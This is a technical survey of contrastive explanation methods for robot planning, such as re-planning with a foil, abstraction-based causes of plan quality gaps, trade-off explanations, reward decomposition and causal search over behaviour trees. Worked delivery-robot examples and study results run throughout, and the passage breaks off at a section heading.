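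The researchers showed four explanations to 29 roboticists with experience in motion planning, and the median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each. The planners that participants normally used got a median of 4 for explaining failures. The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants rated their usual planners from memory and the new explanations on examples the researchers had picked. Also, two of the four examples explained why planning had failed, rather than why the robot took one path instead of another. Three participants wanted the 30-second explanation to include why the other path took longer to find, for instance because it went through a narrow gap.

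### Giving the job to another robot

People may ask why a job went to one robot in a team rather than to another. Reassigning the job can affect every robot's schedule, so the whole team needs a new plan. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets the person reassign a job, then calculates new schedules and routes and compares the result with the original.

If the new assignment is impossible, the explanation gives the job's requirements and the robots' abilities. Otherwise, it lists the changes in time that exceed 10%.

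In one example from a simulated rescue operation, the system has sent an ambulance to clear debris, and the person suggests a dump truck instead. According to the explanation, using the dump truck would lengthen the operation from 45.55 minutes to 63.4, because the ambulance's speed is 40 metres per second and the dump truck's is 4. But the ambulance's real speed is 8 metres per second, and the researchers had deliberately entered the wrong figure. The explanation correctly gives the reason for the system's choice, and so reveals that the choice depended on a mistake.

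(It also describes the change as "32% more time". The actual increase is 39%, and 32% is roughly what you get by dividing by the average of the two times.)

Schneider and colleagues asked 22 people to find and correct errors like this. Half got these explanations, and the other half got tables from an earlier method that showed how each robot's working time would change. The first group fixed 62.7% of the errors and the second 29.5%. The first group also made fewer unnecessary changes, an average of 1.3 compared with 5.2.

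Most of this advantage probably came from showing people the right data. Of the 20 planted errors, 18 were in the robots' abilities or the jobs' requirements, which the new explanations display and the tables don't. The two groups were about equally good at fixing wrong speeds.

The explanations didn't help people judge whether a plan was correct. Before seeing any explanation, the first group correctly judged whether a scenario contained errors 77% of the time. After making their corrections, they were right only 18% of the time, compared with 23% for the group with tables. A scenario with one remaining error is probably harder to recognise as faulty than one with five, but people who trust a plan because they have just corrected it could still be relying on one that contains errors.

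### Describing the gap and finding its cause

"Jerry has to wait for Tom" explains why the hypothetical plan in the warehouse takes longer, but it omits the reason Tom has to come back for pallet 2, which is that he can't set up shelves while carrying it.

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, look for causes of this kind and cite Lipton's Difference Condition as an inspiration. Their method removes something from both the original problem and the restricted one, then solves both again. If the two new plans are equal in quality, whatever was removed is a cause of the difference.

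Each simplified problem is an abstraction, in which every plan for the full problem still works. The method can remove a fact from the whole problem, a condition for an action, an action's duration, or an event that happens at a fixed time. It never removes the foil constraint, since telling users that the plan is slower because they asked for the other truck would not help them.

Their delivery task, here with the numbers from a later version, shows how this works. A driver has to take cereals to a grocer and meat to a butcher. The drive from the depot to the grocer takes 10 minutes, from the grocer to the butcher 15, and from the depot straight to the butcher 20. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. The planner selects the refrigerated truck, and somebody asks why it didn't use the unrefrigerated one. Without loading and unloading, the times are:

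| Problem | Route | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with refrigerated truck | Grocer, then butcher | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| Must use unrefrigerated truck | Butcher, then grocer | 20 + 15 = 35 |
| Must use unrefrigerated truck, but meat never spoils | Grocer, then butcher | 10 + 15 = 25 |

The unrefrigerated truck has to visit the butcher first, because the meat would otherwise arrive after 25 minutes. Removing the spoilage limit closes the ten-minute gap, so the limit is a cause of it. "The unrefrigerated truck has to take a longer route" is also true, but it only describes what happened.

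### Convergence and perturbation

Many removals can close a gap, and some are much too drastic. If driving took no time at all, both trucks would be equally fast, but so would every other truck and route. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, therefore use two measures:

convergence = 1 − D(π_α, πᶜ_α) / D(π, πᶜ)

perturbation = D(π, π_α) / M(π)

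Here π is the original plan and πᶜ is the plan that satisfies the foil. The subscript α marks a plan after the removal. M is the cost of a plan, and D is the difference in cost between two plans. Convergence measures how much of the gap the removal closes, and perturbation measures how much it changes the cost of the original plan.

Removing the spoilage limit gives a convergence of 1 − 0/10 = 1 and a perturbation of 0/25 = 0, which is ideal. Removing all driving times also gives a convergence of 1, but it cuts the original plan from 25 minutes to 0, so the perturbation is 25/25 = 1.

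Convergence can be negative, although Krarup and colleagues treat it as a number between 0 and 1. In the delivery robot example, corridor A costs 13 and corridor B costs 15. If driving takes no time, A costs 3 and B costs 10. The gap grows from 2 to 7 because time was B's only advantage, and the convergence is 1 − 7/2 = −2.5.

If the robot expects no collisions, on the other hand, A costs 12 and B costs 10. The robot would then select B without being forced to, so the original and restricted problems have the same solution and the convergence is 1. The perturbation is 3/13, or about 0.23. Removing the private areas has the same effect. The method therefore gives two complete causes for one choice, although the robot selected A because of both together. It works better for hard limits like spoilage than for a cost that sums several considerations.

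If the foil is impossible, there is no second plan to measure, so the method treats the gap as the cost of the original plan plus a very large penalty. In the delivery task, this happens with a large unrefrigerated truck that is too heavy for the bridge between the depot and the butcher. It has to go through the grocer's, and the meat spoils. Removing the weight limit makes the delivery possible, but it takes 35 minutes, ten more than the original. The convergence is therefore below 1, though a large enough penalty brings it as close to 1 as you like.

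### How people explain the same gaps

In the 2026 paper, Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people explain plans in this way. They gave 20 people four planning tasks: the deliveries, a satellite that takes pictures, a construction project and a planetary rover. Each task came with the best plan and two constraints that made it slower or impossible. Participants explained why, which gave 160 explanations.

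The researchers classed 123 of these as causal and 37 as descriptive. They then looked for the part of the problem that each explanation gave as the reason, removed it, and measured the effect. They could do this for 151 explanations, or 94%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any mention of a condition, a duration or a limit counted as an abstraction, even in a descriptive explanation.

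What people blamed is more informative. The explanations contained 265 abstractions:

| Effect of the removal | Number |
|---|---|
| Closes the gap without changing the cost of the original plan | 127 |
| Closes the gap but changes the cost of the original plan | 32 |
| Closes part of the gap | 58 |
| Doesn't close the gap at all | 48 |

So 60% were complete causes by this measure, and most of those did not change the original plan's cost. Some of the classifications are odd, though. For the unrefrigerated truck, the most common reason was the longer travel time (16 mentions), followed by refrigeration (12) and the spoilage limit (11). The paper puts travel time in the first row of the table, which is hard to reconcile with the formula because removing driving times would make the original plan faster too.

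Some of the 48 irrelevant reasons were honest mistakes. In the satellite task, several people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite can do this while doing other things, so it doesn't delay the plan.

For the truck that was too heavy, the weight limit was the most common reason, with 16 mentions. It counts as only a partial cause, because the delivery would still take ten minutes longer without it. But the researchers had asked why the task was impossible, and removing the limit makes it possible. The limit fully answers that question, yet a program that accepts only reasons that account for the whole difference between the two plans would miss it.

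The researchers also expected each explanation to correspond to a single abstraction, but only 71 of the 151 did. The other 80 needed between two and five. A program that always looks for one cause will probably give shorter explanations than people do.

### Searching for a cause

The method finds causes by trial and error, solving two planning problems for each attempt. On the 2024 version of the delivery task, where meat lasts 22 minutes, the first search tried 585 combinations of removals. Of these, 489 closed the gap to within a small tolerance, but the researchers counted only 8 as optimal.

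The first of the eight removed the fact that records which goods are in which truck. The refrigerated truck could then stay at the depot and keep the meat fresh while the unrefrigerated truck delivered it. This closes the gap perfectly, but nobody would accept it as an explanation. Removing the spoilage limit, another of the eight, makes more sense, but the program can't determine that from the measures.

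The search could also be slow. For a rover that had lost the ability to sample soil and rock, the search took 10,295 seconds, or nearly three hours, to find the first combination that made the task possible again.

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, made three main changes to reduce the number of attempts:

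- The program ignores the order of removals. With 21 possible removals, there are 7,980 ways to pick three in order but only 1,330 different sets of three.
- It doesn't add anything to a set that already closes the gap.
- It otherwise keeps adding to a set only while the restricted plan still costs more than the original plan did. Further removals can only make plans cheaper, so they would take the plans further from the original cost.

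They also tried three rules for choosing what to remove next. The fastest ranks removals higher if they change fewer of the original plan's actions, counting those that appear in the plan only before or only after the removal. With this rule, the program took an average of 218 seconds to find a first suitable abstraction, meaning one that closes the gap completely. A breadth-first search, which tries all single removals before any pairs, took 323 seconds with the same three changes. Finding the first suitable abstraction that also left the original cost unchanged took 327 seconds with the fastest rule and 429 seconds with breadth-first search.

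The fastest rule found an average of six causes (suitable abstractions) per problem. A rule that prefers the smallest remaining gap averaged eight, but took 232 seconds to find the first, 14 seconds longer than the fastest rule. The wider choice may be worth the extra wait, since the first cause found can be as strange as the truck that works as a fridge.

Krarup and colleagues call their abstractions "human-aligned" because the abstractions share properties with the explanations in the study. They justify small sets of removals partly by saying that people tend to use fewer abstractions, which overstates the study's findings. Their test problems used random constraints instead of questions from people, and they have not yet tested whether people find the resulting explanations satisfying.

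Even 218 seconds is too long for somebody who has stopped a robot in a corridor to ask a question. The delay matters less to planetary rover teams, who can spend several hours planning a day's work.

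## Explaining a choice between competing goals

Going through corridor B would save the delivery robot 5 minutes, but it would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4 and take the robot through 3 more private areas. Re-planning produces lists of differences like this one, which explain the choice only if the person also knows how much each difference counts.

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for explaining choices of this kind. Much like the delivery robot, the paper's robot crosses a building and tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of areas where it would disturb people.

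### Costs in units that people know

To compare routes, a planner needs only one number for each action. Sukkerd and colleagues have the designer keep the quantities behind that number as well. Every location on the map has a label (public, semi-private or private), and every move has a distance and a density of obstacles. The program uses these to work out what each action adds to the trip:

cost of an action = k₁ × minutes + k₂ × expected collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

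The k's are weights. For the delivery robot, they are 1, 10 and 1.

The explanation then reports each quantity in a way that suits it. Time has a standard unit, so the robot can just give the minutes. Collisions are events, so it gives the expected number. (Even this takes some translating, since 0.1 expected collisions means roughly one collision in ten trips.)

Intrusiveness has no unit. A designer might assign 1 point to a semi-private room and 2 to a private one, but a total of 4 could mean two private rooms or four semi-private ones. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore report the number of locations at each level of intrusiveness, such as "somewhat intrusive at 2 locations".

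### An alternative for each objective

Suppose the third corridor from earlier is also available. It takes 12 minutes, with 0.1 expected collisions and 1 private area. Its cost is 14, compared with 13 for A.

The program takes one objective at a time and checks whether another policy would improve it. For time, it works like this:

1. It sets a bound. A takes 10 minutes, so if the program looks for a saving of at least 3 minutes, the bound is 7.
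2. It reduces the weight on time to almost nothing, because the bound already guarantees a faster trip.
3. It solves the planning problem again and takes the policy with the lowest remaining cost that respects the bound.

The key constraint is:

sum over all states s and actions a of [ x(s, a) × minutes(s, a) ] ≤ θ

Here x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, and θ is the bound. The left side is therefore the expected length of the whole trip.

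For the three corridors, the results are:

| Objective | Value for A | Best alternative that improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes | B, which saves 5 minutes but adds 0.4 expected collisions and 3 private areas |
| Expected collisions | 0.1 | None |
| Private areas | 2 | Third corridor, which avoids 1 private area but takes 2 minutes longer |

Nothing beats A on collisions, so the explanation simply says that A already has the lowest number.

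Minimising the remaining cost keeps the comparison fair. If a fourth corridor also took five minutes but crossed nine private areas, the robot could make A look good by comparing it with that corridor. The program would still pick B for the comparison, because B is the least harmful way to save the time.

The usual method for solving a problem with such a bound can produce a policy that chooses actions at random. With a bound of 7.5 minutes, for example, the robot could choose A or B with equal probability and meet the bound on average. Meeting it on average doesn't help somebody waiting for one parcel, and a random choice is awkward to explain. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow only one action in each state, which turns the calculation into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

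### Alternatives that are too close

If the program accepts any time saving, it may return a trip through A that cuts one corner more tightly and arrives five seconds earlier. Someone told that the robot rejected this trip learns almost nothing about its priorities. But if the program requires a saving of 6 minutes, no corridor is fast enough, and the explanation would leave out B.

The solution is a soft bound, which a policy can exceed with a penalty for each minute over. The alternative still can't be slower than the robot's own route. With a bound of 4 minutes, B is 1 minute over and A, the robot's own route, is 6 over. Leaving out time, B scores 10 points and A scores 3, and the program returns the route with the lowest total. A penalty of 2 points per minute brings B to 12 and A to 15, so the program returns B. A penalty of 1 point per minute brings B to 11 and A to 9, so it returns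 A.

The penalty thus needs careful tuning. Sukkerd and colleagues leave open how to choose it, and also how to choose the bound.

### The gain, the loss and the verdict

The program puts each comparison into a fixed sentence pattern, which states what the alternative would improve, what it would make worse, and that the improvement isn't worth it. For the delivery robot, this gives:

"I could arrive 5 minutes earlier by taking corridor B, but that would add 0.4 expected collisions and take me through 3 more private areas. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra collision risk and intrusion."

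This answer explains the choice by its consequences, both good and bad. Many explanations would mention only the collisions and the private areas, and a person who knew that B was faster might suspect that the robot had overlooked B's speed.

The last sentence reports the result of adding up the points without explaining why the time isn't worth it, and a person can't check the addition without the weights. In an experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, their explanations helped people judge whether a route suited a given set of priorities, and the gains and losses may be enough for that purpose. Anyone who wants to change the robot's behaviour also needs to know its priorities.

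### Keeping the rewards separate

To find its alternatives, this method needs a model of the building. A robot that learned by trial and error may not have one, but it can use the reward decomposition of Juozapaitis and colleagues. The separate forecasts for each type of reward c add up to the action's Q-value:

Q(s, a) = sum over all c of Q_c(s, a)

The explanation is the difference for each type:

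Δ_c = Q_c(s, X) − Q_c(s, Y)

As in the earlier example, A needs both of its advantages over B, collisions (+4) and private areas (+3), to outweigh the 5 points it loses on time. The program finds the smallest sufficient set by adding advantages, largest first, until their total outweighs the losses.

The program can also shorten the list of disadvantages. It drops the smallest advantage, which leaves a total of 4, and looks for the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than 4. Time alone does, so both advantages are needed to outweigh it. If A also used half a point more battery, the explanation would leave the battery out.

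Erwig, Fern and colleagues tested how short such explanations can be, using an earlier version of the method, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning may strike, with a separate reward type for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one position, it moved right rather than up. Compared with moving up, moving right had disadvantages totaling 0.20, and three advantages totaling 0.22 were enough to outweigh them. Compared with moving left, it had disadvantages of 0.12, and an advantage of 0.14 from a single fruit was enough.

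One reward type was enough in the vast majority of the paper's comparisons. This may be true less often for robots with a few conflicting objectives, since even the choice between the two corridors takes two advantages to explain.

The explanations are short partly because they deal with only one foil. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, had already looked for the smallest set of reasons, but that set had to show that an action was better than every other action. For the delivery robot, such an explanation would have to cite collisions and private areas to show that the chosen corridor was better than B, and time to show that it was better than the third corridor. The person would hear about all three objectives whichever corridor they had in mind.

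The separate forecasts also have to be about the same future. Suppose the robot is approaching the corridors, and each forecast is based on the best choice for its own objective. The time forecast is then for B (5 points), the privacy forecast for the third corridor (1 point), and the collision forecast for either A or the third corridor (1 point). These add up to 7 points, but no single trip has that total. The lowest total for any possible trip is 13.

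This was the cause of the fault described earlier, where an agent walked into a wall because it expected gold that it never collected. To prevent it, Juozapaitis and colleagues first find the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state s′, and then move every forecast towards

r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of type c that the agent just received and γ is the discount factor. They prove that the forecasts become correct if the program keeps them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

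Reward decomposition compares single actions and assumes that the robot follows its usual policy afterwards. If the robot would turn round soon after entering B, the reward differences describe only that short detour. Sukkerd and colleagues instead compare complete policies.

### Where the choice flips

The weights are the part of the explanation that a person is most likely to disagree with. Let w be the number of points for one collision. Then:

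- A costs 10 + 0.1w + 2 = 12 + 0.1w
- B costs 5 + 0.5w + 5 = 10 + 0.5w

The costs are equal when 0.4w = 2, which gives w = 5 and a cost of 12.5 for each corridor. At any lower weight, the robot selects B.

The actual weight of 10 means that the robot would accept a ten-minute delay to avoid one collision. Whoever set up the robot made that value judgement. If most collisions are gentle bumps against a chair, the office manager may think avoiding one is worth three or four minutes at most. In that case, the robot should have used B, even if every forecast was correct.

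The same calculation works for the other weights:

| Weight | Current value | Robot selects B | Robot selects the third corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 | Above 1.4 | Below 0.5 |
| One expected collision | 10 | Below 5 | Never |
| One private area | 1 | Below 0.33 | Above 2 |

The choice of A is fairly sensitive to the value of time, since raising that value by just over 40% would change the choice. The weight on collisions would have to fall by half to have the same effect.

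People can sometimes work out limits on the weights from the explanation. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives the example of a robot that takes a two-minute corridor with a collision probability of 0.05 rather than a one-minute corridor with a probability of 0.2. If only time and collisions matter, a collision must count for more than 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, minutes of travel time.

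With three objectives, a reader can easily infer the wrong weights. Someone who reads the explanation for A and assumes that privacy hardly counts would conclude that the robot treats a collision as equivalent to more than 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 minutes. The real figure is 10 minutes, and the private areas account for the difference. It would be safer for the explanation to state the weights.

In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni address the general problem of finding the smallest change to a map that makes the person's path the best one. Sometimes no permitted change is enough. Similarly, sometimes no choice of weights makes an option the best one. Suppose another corridor takes 8 minutes, with 0.4 expected collisions and 4 private areas. It is faster than A and better than B on the other two objectives, so some people may consider it a good compromise. But it is worse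 than the average of A and B on all three objectives, so whatever the weights are, at least one of A and B will have a lower weighted sum, and a robot that minimises that sum will never select this corridor.

### Weights that don't mean what they seem to

A weight of "10 minutes per collision" is at least in units that people can argue about. Many systems instead convert each objective to a scale from 0 to 1 and use weights that add up to 1. In *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023) show how difficult these are to interpret. Their robot has two paths, and each score shows how far the path is from the worst value on that objective:

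| | Path through rooms | Path past obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3.41 (score 0.15) | 4 (score 0) |
| Collision cost | 1 (score 0.5) | 2 (score 0) |
| Intrusiveness | 3 (score 0) | 0 (score 1) |

With equal weights, the robot takes the path past the obstacles, which has an average score of 0.33, against 0.22 for the other path. It is longer and riskier, but it avoids the rooms. Even with equal weights, intrusiveness affects the choice more than distance does, because the gap between the paths is nearly seven times as large for intrusiveness.

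The scales can also change when the options change. Suppose someone opens another path that is as long and as obstructed as the one past the obstacles, but has an intrusiveness of 6. The robot would have no reason to use it. But it becomes the worst case for intrusiveness, so the intrusiveness score of the path through the rooms rises from 0 to 0.5, and that path's average rises to 0.38. The robot now goes through the rooms, even though the weights and the two original paths are the same.

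A real building has too many routes for anyone to find all the flip points, the weights at which the robot's behaviour changes, by hand. Wohlrab and colleagues run the planner with many combinations of weights and record the resulting policies. They then train a decision tree that splits the results at the flip points. The output is a set of statistical plots, which are better suited to the engineers who set the weights than to bystanders.

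Learned policies add another difficulty, because changing a weight usually means retraining the robot. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) states that designers mostly choose weights by trial and error, and that a small change can produce drastically different behaviour after retraining. Lowering the weight on collisions might therefore change much more than the choice of corridor.

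Some learned policies take the weights as an input, so people can change them without retraining. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) studies simulated robots of this type, including one that trades speed against energy. It groups short stretches of movement into patterns, trains new policies, each with one pattern left out, and measures how each objective changes. Long leaps, for example, make the robot faster but use more energy. This shows people what the robot does differently when it favours speed, which totals for speed and energy wouldn't show.

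### What the explanation leaves out

An explanation in terms of objectives can only cover the objectives included in the model. Mone and colleagues give the example of a submarine that tries to collect treasure and save time. Two policies can have nearly the same values for treasure and time, although one sends the submarine left and the other right. If the waters on the right are more dangerous and the model doesn't include this, the two policies will look almost interchangeable in the explanation.

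The soft bound has this problem too. Sukkerd and colleagues avoid alternatives with similar values because those alternatives show little about the trade-off, but such an alternative may differ in a way that matters a lot to people. Mone and colleagues' program searches for pairs of policies that behave very differently despite similar values. It can't determine whether the difference is important, so a person has to check each pair.

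Sometimes a person's objection reveals an objective the robot is missing. If someone replies that there is an exam in a room along corridor A, the problem is that the robot's formula has no term for noise, not that its weights are wrong. Krarup and colleagues similarly note that explanations may reveal preferences or goals that the model lacks.

The model can also contain objectives that nobody values for their own sake. Designers often add "shaping" rewards to guide a robot towards good behaviour while it learns. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a spacecraft and found that its decisions depended almost entirely on these rewards. Near the landing pad, it fired its main engine mainly because of the rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad, and the penalty for crashing had little influence. Explaining this choice as an attempt to avoid a crash would have been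 wrong, even though it would have sounded more sensible.

Finally, Sukkerd and colleagues' method selects the alternatives automatically, at most one for each objective, and only from options that no other option matches or beats on every objective. This excludes waiting eight minutes for the crowd in B to clear, even though the person may have that option in mind.

Garlan describes an extension in which a new plan must satisfy a constraint taken from the person's question, such as waiting until somebody moves an obstacle. For the delivery robot, the answer would be that waiting and using B takes 3 minutes longer than A and crosses 3 more private areas, without reducing the expected number of collisions. This answer doesn't depend on the weights, so the person can accept it even if they would weigh the goals differently.

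## Working out what would have made the robot select the alternative

The delivery robot would have selected corridor B if B had had fewer than 0.3 expected collisions. Finding that condition took one line of arithmetic because the robot has a cost formula and only two routes to compare. Many robots, including most that run on behaviour trees, have no such formula. A program can still search for such a condition by changing something about the situation, working out what the robot would have done, and repeating this until the robot would have selected the foil. This is difficult because changing one thing in the world usually changes others as well.

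### Interventions

Suppose B gets crowded when people go to lunch, and the canteen switches on a sign at the same time. In a month of records, the robot uses A whenever the sign is on and B whenever it is off. A program that only looks for patterns could conclude that the robot would have selected B if the sign had been off. If the office manager believed this and switched off the sign, the robot would still go through A because B would still be crowded.

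Love and colleagues warn that a method that doesn't model causes can pick out a variable that is only correlated with the true cause. A **causal model** guards against this by recording which variables affect which. In this example, lunchtime affects both the crowd and the sign. The crowd affects the expected collisions, which affect the robot's choice, but the sign doesn't affect any other variable.

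To test a change, the program performs an **intervention**, written Do(X = x). It cuts X off from its usual causes, sets it to x, and recalculates everything that depends on X. Corridor A costs 13 throughout:

| Intervention | Sign | Expected collisions in B | Cost of B | Robot selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 0.5 | 15 | A |
| Do(sign = off) | Off | 0.5 | 15 | A |
| Do(crowd = none) | On | 0.1 | 11 | B |
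| Do(lunchtime = no) | Off | 0.1 | 11 | B |

The crowd and lunchtime are both correct answers, but the sign isn't. An intervention changes a variable's effects but not its causes, so when the program removes the crowd, it is still lunchtime and the sign stays on.

A program can also go wrong by changing too little. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, explain the decisions of a robot that stood in the entrance hall of a university building and tried to get people to talk to it. It addressed the person with the highest score, where

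score = confidence in the person's detected pose × engagement

If nobody scored high enough, the robot addressed no one in particular. For an earlier version of the system, *Towards Explainable Proactive Robot Interactions for Groups of People in Unstructured Environments* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2024) defined engagement as mutual gaze divided by distance in metres, capped at 1.

Say Ann is 2 metres away, with a gaze score of 0.9 and a pose confidence of 0.8. Her engagement is 0.45 and her score is 0.36. Ben scores 0.24, so the robot addresses Ann. If Ann had been more than 3 metres away, her engagement would have been below 0.3 and her score below 0.24, and the robot would have addressed Ben. The robot therefore chose Ann rather than Ben because she was less than 3 metres away. But a program that changed her distance and left her engagement at 0.45 would report that distance made no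 difference.

The robot's explanation program tests many values of each variable and reports a threshold only if every value beyond it would have changed the decision. It does this in real time, and its causal model grows or shrinks as people enter and leave the hall.

### Searching a behaviour tree

Earlier programs explained a robot's action by naming a part of the behaviour tree above that action. In *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) label the parts of a tree as goals, subgoals, steps and actions. When asked why it is picking up a gear, a robot using their program might answer that it is putting together a gearbox kit.

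This doesn't help explain a choice between two corridors, because the goal above both is to deliver the parcel, which is a reason to use either. The program also can't explain why the robot didn't go through B, because it starts from the running action, and the action of going through B never ran. According to Love and colleagues, a later extension adds the conditions the tree checked along the way, but it still can't accept a foil.

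Their own method turns the whole tree into a causal model. Suppose the delivery robot runs on this tree:

- Deliver the parcel (fallback)
  - Use corridor B (sequence)
    - Check that B is clear
    - Go through B
  - Go through corridor A

While the robot runs, the program saves every change to the robot's variables, along with what each part of the tree did and returned. With these records, it can restore the situation at any past decision.

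The causal model has two variables for each part of the tree, one for whether it ran and one for what it returned. Each action also has a variable for what the robot decided to do. The shape of the tree determines how these variables affect one another. For example, "go through B" runs only if the check succeeds, and "go through corridor A" runs only if "use corridor B" fails.

The shape doesn't show why the check would fail, so somebody who knows the robot has to list the variables that each check or action reads and the ones it can change. They also have to describe how the variables affect one another, for example that the corridor fills up at lunchtime. An action can change a variable that a later check reads, so the model keeps separate copies of the variable for different stages of the run. Otherwise the variable could be one of its own causes.

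A query has the form why(fact, foil). Suppose somebody asks why the check failed rather than succeeded. The program looks only at variables that could have affected the result, and there are four: whether the tree ran, whether "use corridor B" ran, whether the check ran, and whether B was clear. If the tree or the branch or the check had not run, the check would have reported neither success nor failure, which removes the fact without producing the foil. Making B clear does produce the foil, so the answer is that B wasn't clear. (Love and colleagues work through the same tree with abstract labels.)

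We can explain why the robot didn't go through corridor B by saying either that the check failed or that the corridor wasn't clear. These describe the same reason at two levels, and most people would only want to hear about the corridor.

The program tries each change on its own before it tries any pairs, and stops at the smallest number of changes that works. If the robot needs corridor B to be clear and unlocked, and B is crowded and locked, the answer has to include both changes.

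For the caregiver in the memory exercise, the answer was that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence instead of ending the task. The program finds this by restoring the recorded situation and rerunning the deciding part of the tree with other levels of frustration. It runs the robot's actual code, so it doesn't have to infer the rule. But it tests continuous values only at intervals, so the true cut-off could be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8.

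### How well the search works

Love and colleagues tested their program by running a tree twice, changing one starting variable for the second run. If the robot behaved differently, they asked the program why and checked whether its answers included that variable.

They did this 1,800 times with random trees, which had up to eight checks and actions and up to 12 variables. The change affected the robot's behaviour in 687 cases, and the program identified the right variable in all of them. No answer took longer than 0.37 seconds.

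They also tested a full version of the memory exercise, with a 33-part tree, 26 variables and simulated users. Compared with a typical user, the altered users were very frustrated or had no attention, no memory or very slow reactions. This changed the robot's behaviour in 196 of 200 cases. The program again found the right variable every time, in 0.52 seconds on average and 1.3 seconds at most. (Two language models with the same information often missed it.)

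The perfect score is unsurprising. The program tries every single change, and changing the variable back always restores the original behaviour, so it could hardly miss the right one unless it had a bug. The tests are good evidence that the search works, but they can't show whether the causal model correctly describes what frustrates real people, because the simulated users follow the same rules as the model.

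The tests also don't show how long the program takes when an answer requires more than one change, because one change was always enough. For the frustrated users, the program tried about 400 changes in 0.7 seconds. At that speed, trying every pair of those changes would take about two minutes.

Missing knowledge limits the answers too. If the designer forgets to record that a long sequence raises frustration, the program can't trace the user's frustration back to the robot's choice of sequence. The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result. Love and colleagues think this is probably its biggest limitation, since sensors are noisy and actions sometimes fail.

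### Why the robot failed

When people ask why a robot failed, the foil is success. A program can search for the conditions that would have led to success, even though success isn't an option the robot can select.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, studied robots that stack one cube on another. They simulated 20,000 attempts, each with random offsets, drop height and colours. They then trained a causal Bayesian network, a causal model that works with probabilities, on the results.

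The results can be treated as causal because the settings are random. If a careless operator had always handled the red cubes, red would be correlated with failure in the records. The simulation sets the colour at random, and colour has no effect in the resulting network.

After a failure, the program starts from the settings of that attempt and changes them one at a time until the predicted chance of success is above 80%. In one example, the robot dropped a cube from 5 centimetres, 1.5 centimetres off centre, with a predicted 58% chance of success. A drop from between 3.2 and 4.5 centimetres would have raised that to 91%, so the explanation is that the robot dropped the cube from too high. Centring the cube better would also have been enough. The program reports the first solution it finds, which depends on the order in which it tries the settings.

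An attempt with a 58% chance of success is more likely to succeed than fail, so this failure may just have been bad luck. Marfil and colleagues use Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. They place the cube-stacking method on the second rung, doing, because it predicts what generally happens when a robot drops cubes from a given height. Working out whether this particular cube would have stayed on requires the third rung, imagining.

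Stacking also worked from greater drop heights in the simulation than in reality. With real robots, it started to fail at around 2 or 3.5 centimetres, so a drop from the suggested height might have failed too.

In a second task, a robot dropped a ball into a container. According to the model, it succeeded 69% of the time with bowls and 25% with glasses. Curvature varies with container type, so it is probably correlated with success in the data. In the causal model, however, curvature has no effect, and the difference between containers comes from their height and width. The data alone didn't settle this. The program couldn't determine the direction of four links it found between the containers' properties, so the researchers set those directions by hand.

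An action can cause a failure that only appears several actions later. If the second cube in a tower is slightly off centre, for example, the tower may stand until the robot adds the fourth. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) therefore puts several actions into one model, so that an explanation can cite an earlier one. The method also runs the search before the robot acts, and if the model predicts a failure, the robot moves to the nearest settings that should work. This cut errors by 97% when the robot stacked one cube and prevented about 75% of them when it stacked three.

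### The smallest change to a map

For a route, the condition can be a change to the map. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão and colleagues let a person draw the path they expected, and then look for the smallest change that would make it the best one. Their map of a university campus consists of polygons that are either easy or hard to cross. A metre costs 1 on easy ground and 8 on hard ground, such as stairs. The problem is to

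change as few labels as possible, so that cost of the person's path ≤ cost of every other path.

Making the person's path beat every other path is difficult, because a change that rules out the current best path may only send the robot to a third one. The program therefore works in rounds. It finds the current best path, changes the map so that the person's path beats it, and checks whether another path is now the best. If so, it starts another round in which the person's path has to beat all the paths found so far.

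In one example, the robot walks a long way round a building, and the person asks why it doesn't take a shorter path that includes stairs. For the robot to choose the shorter path, two staircases would have to be easy to cross. The program found this change, which involves 14 polygons, in half a second. A more general search, which tries one change after another, took 49 minutes to find an answer.

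Alsheeb and Brandão (2023), in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, apply the idea to London streets, where the conditions are closed roads, one-way rules, congestion and speed limits. When they asked why the fastest route didn't follow a straighter line, the program's explanation was that Endell Street was closed and part of Long Acre was one-way. *Why did my robot choose this path?* takes a similar approach to off-road robots, with terrain and elevation as the conditions.

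People may also name only a place and ask why the route doesn't go through it. Many routes can go through that place, and the shortest may not need the fewest changes to become optimal. In one test, the shortest needed 11 changes, but a search over other routes found one that needed 4.

### Choosing which conditions to report

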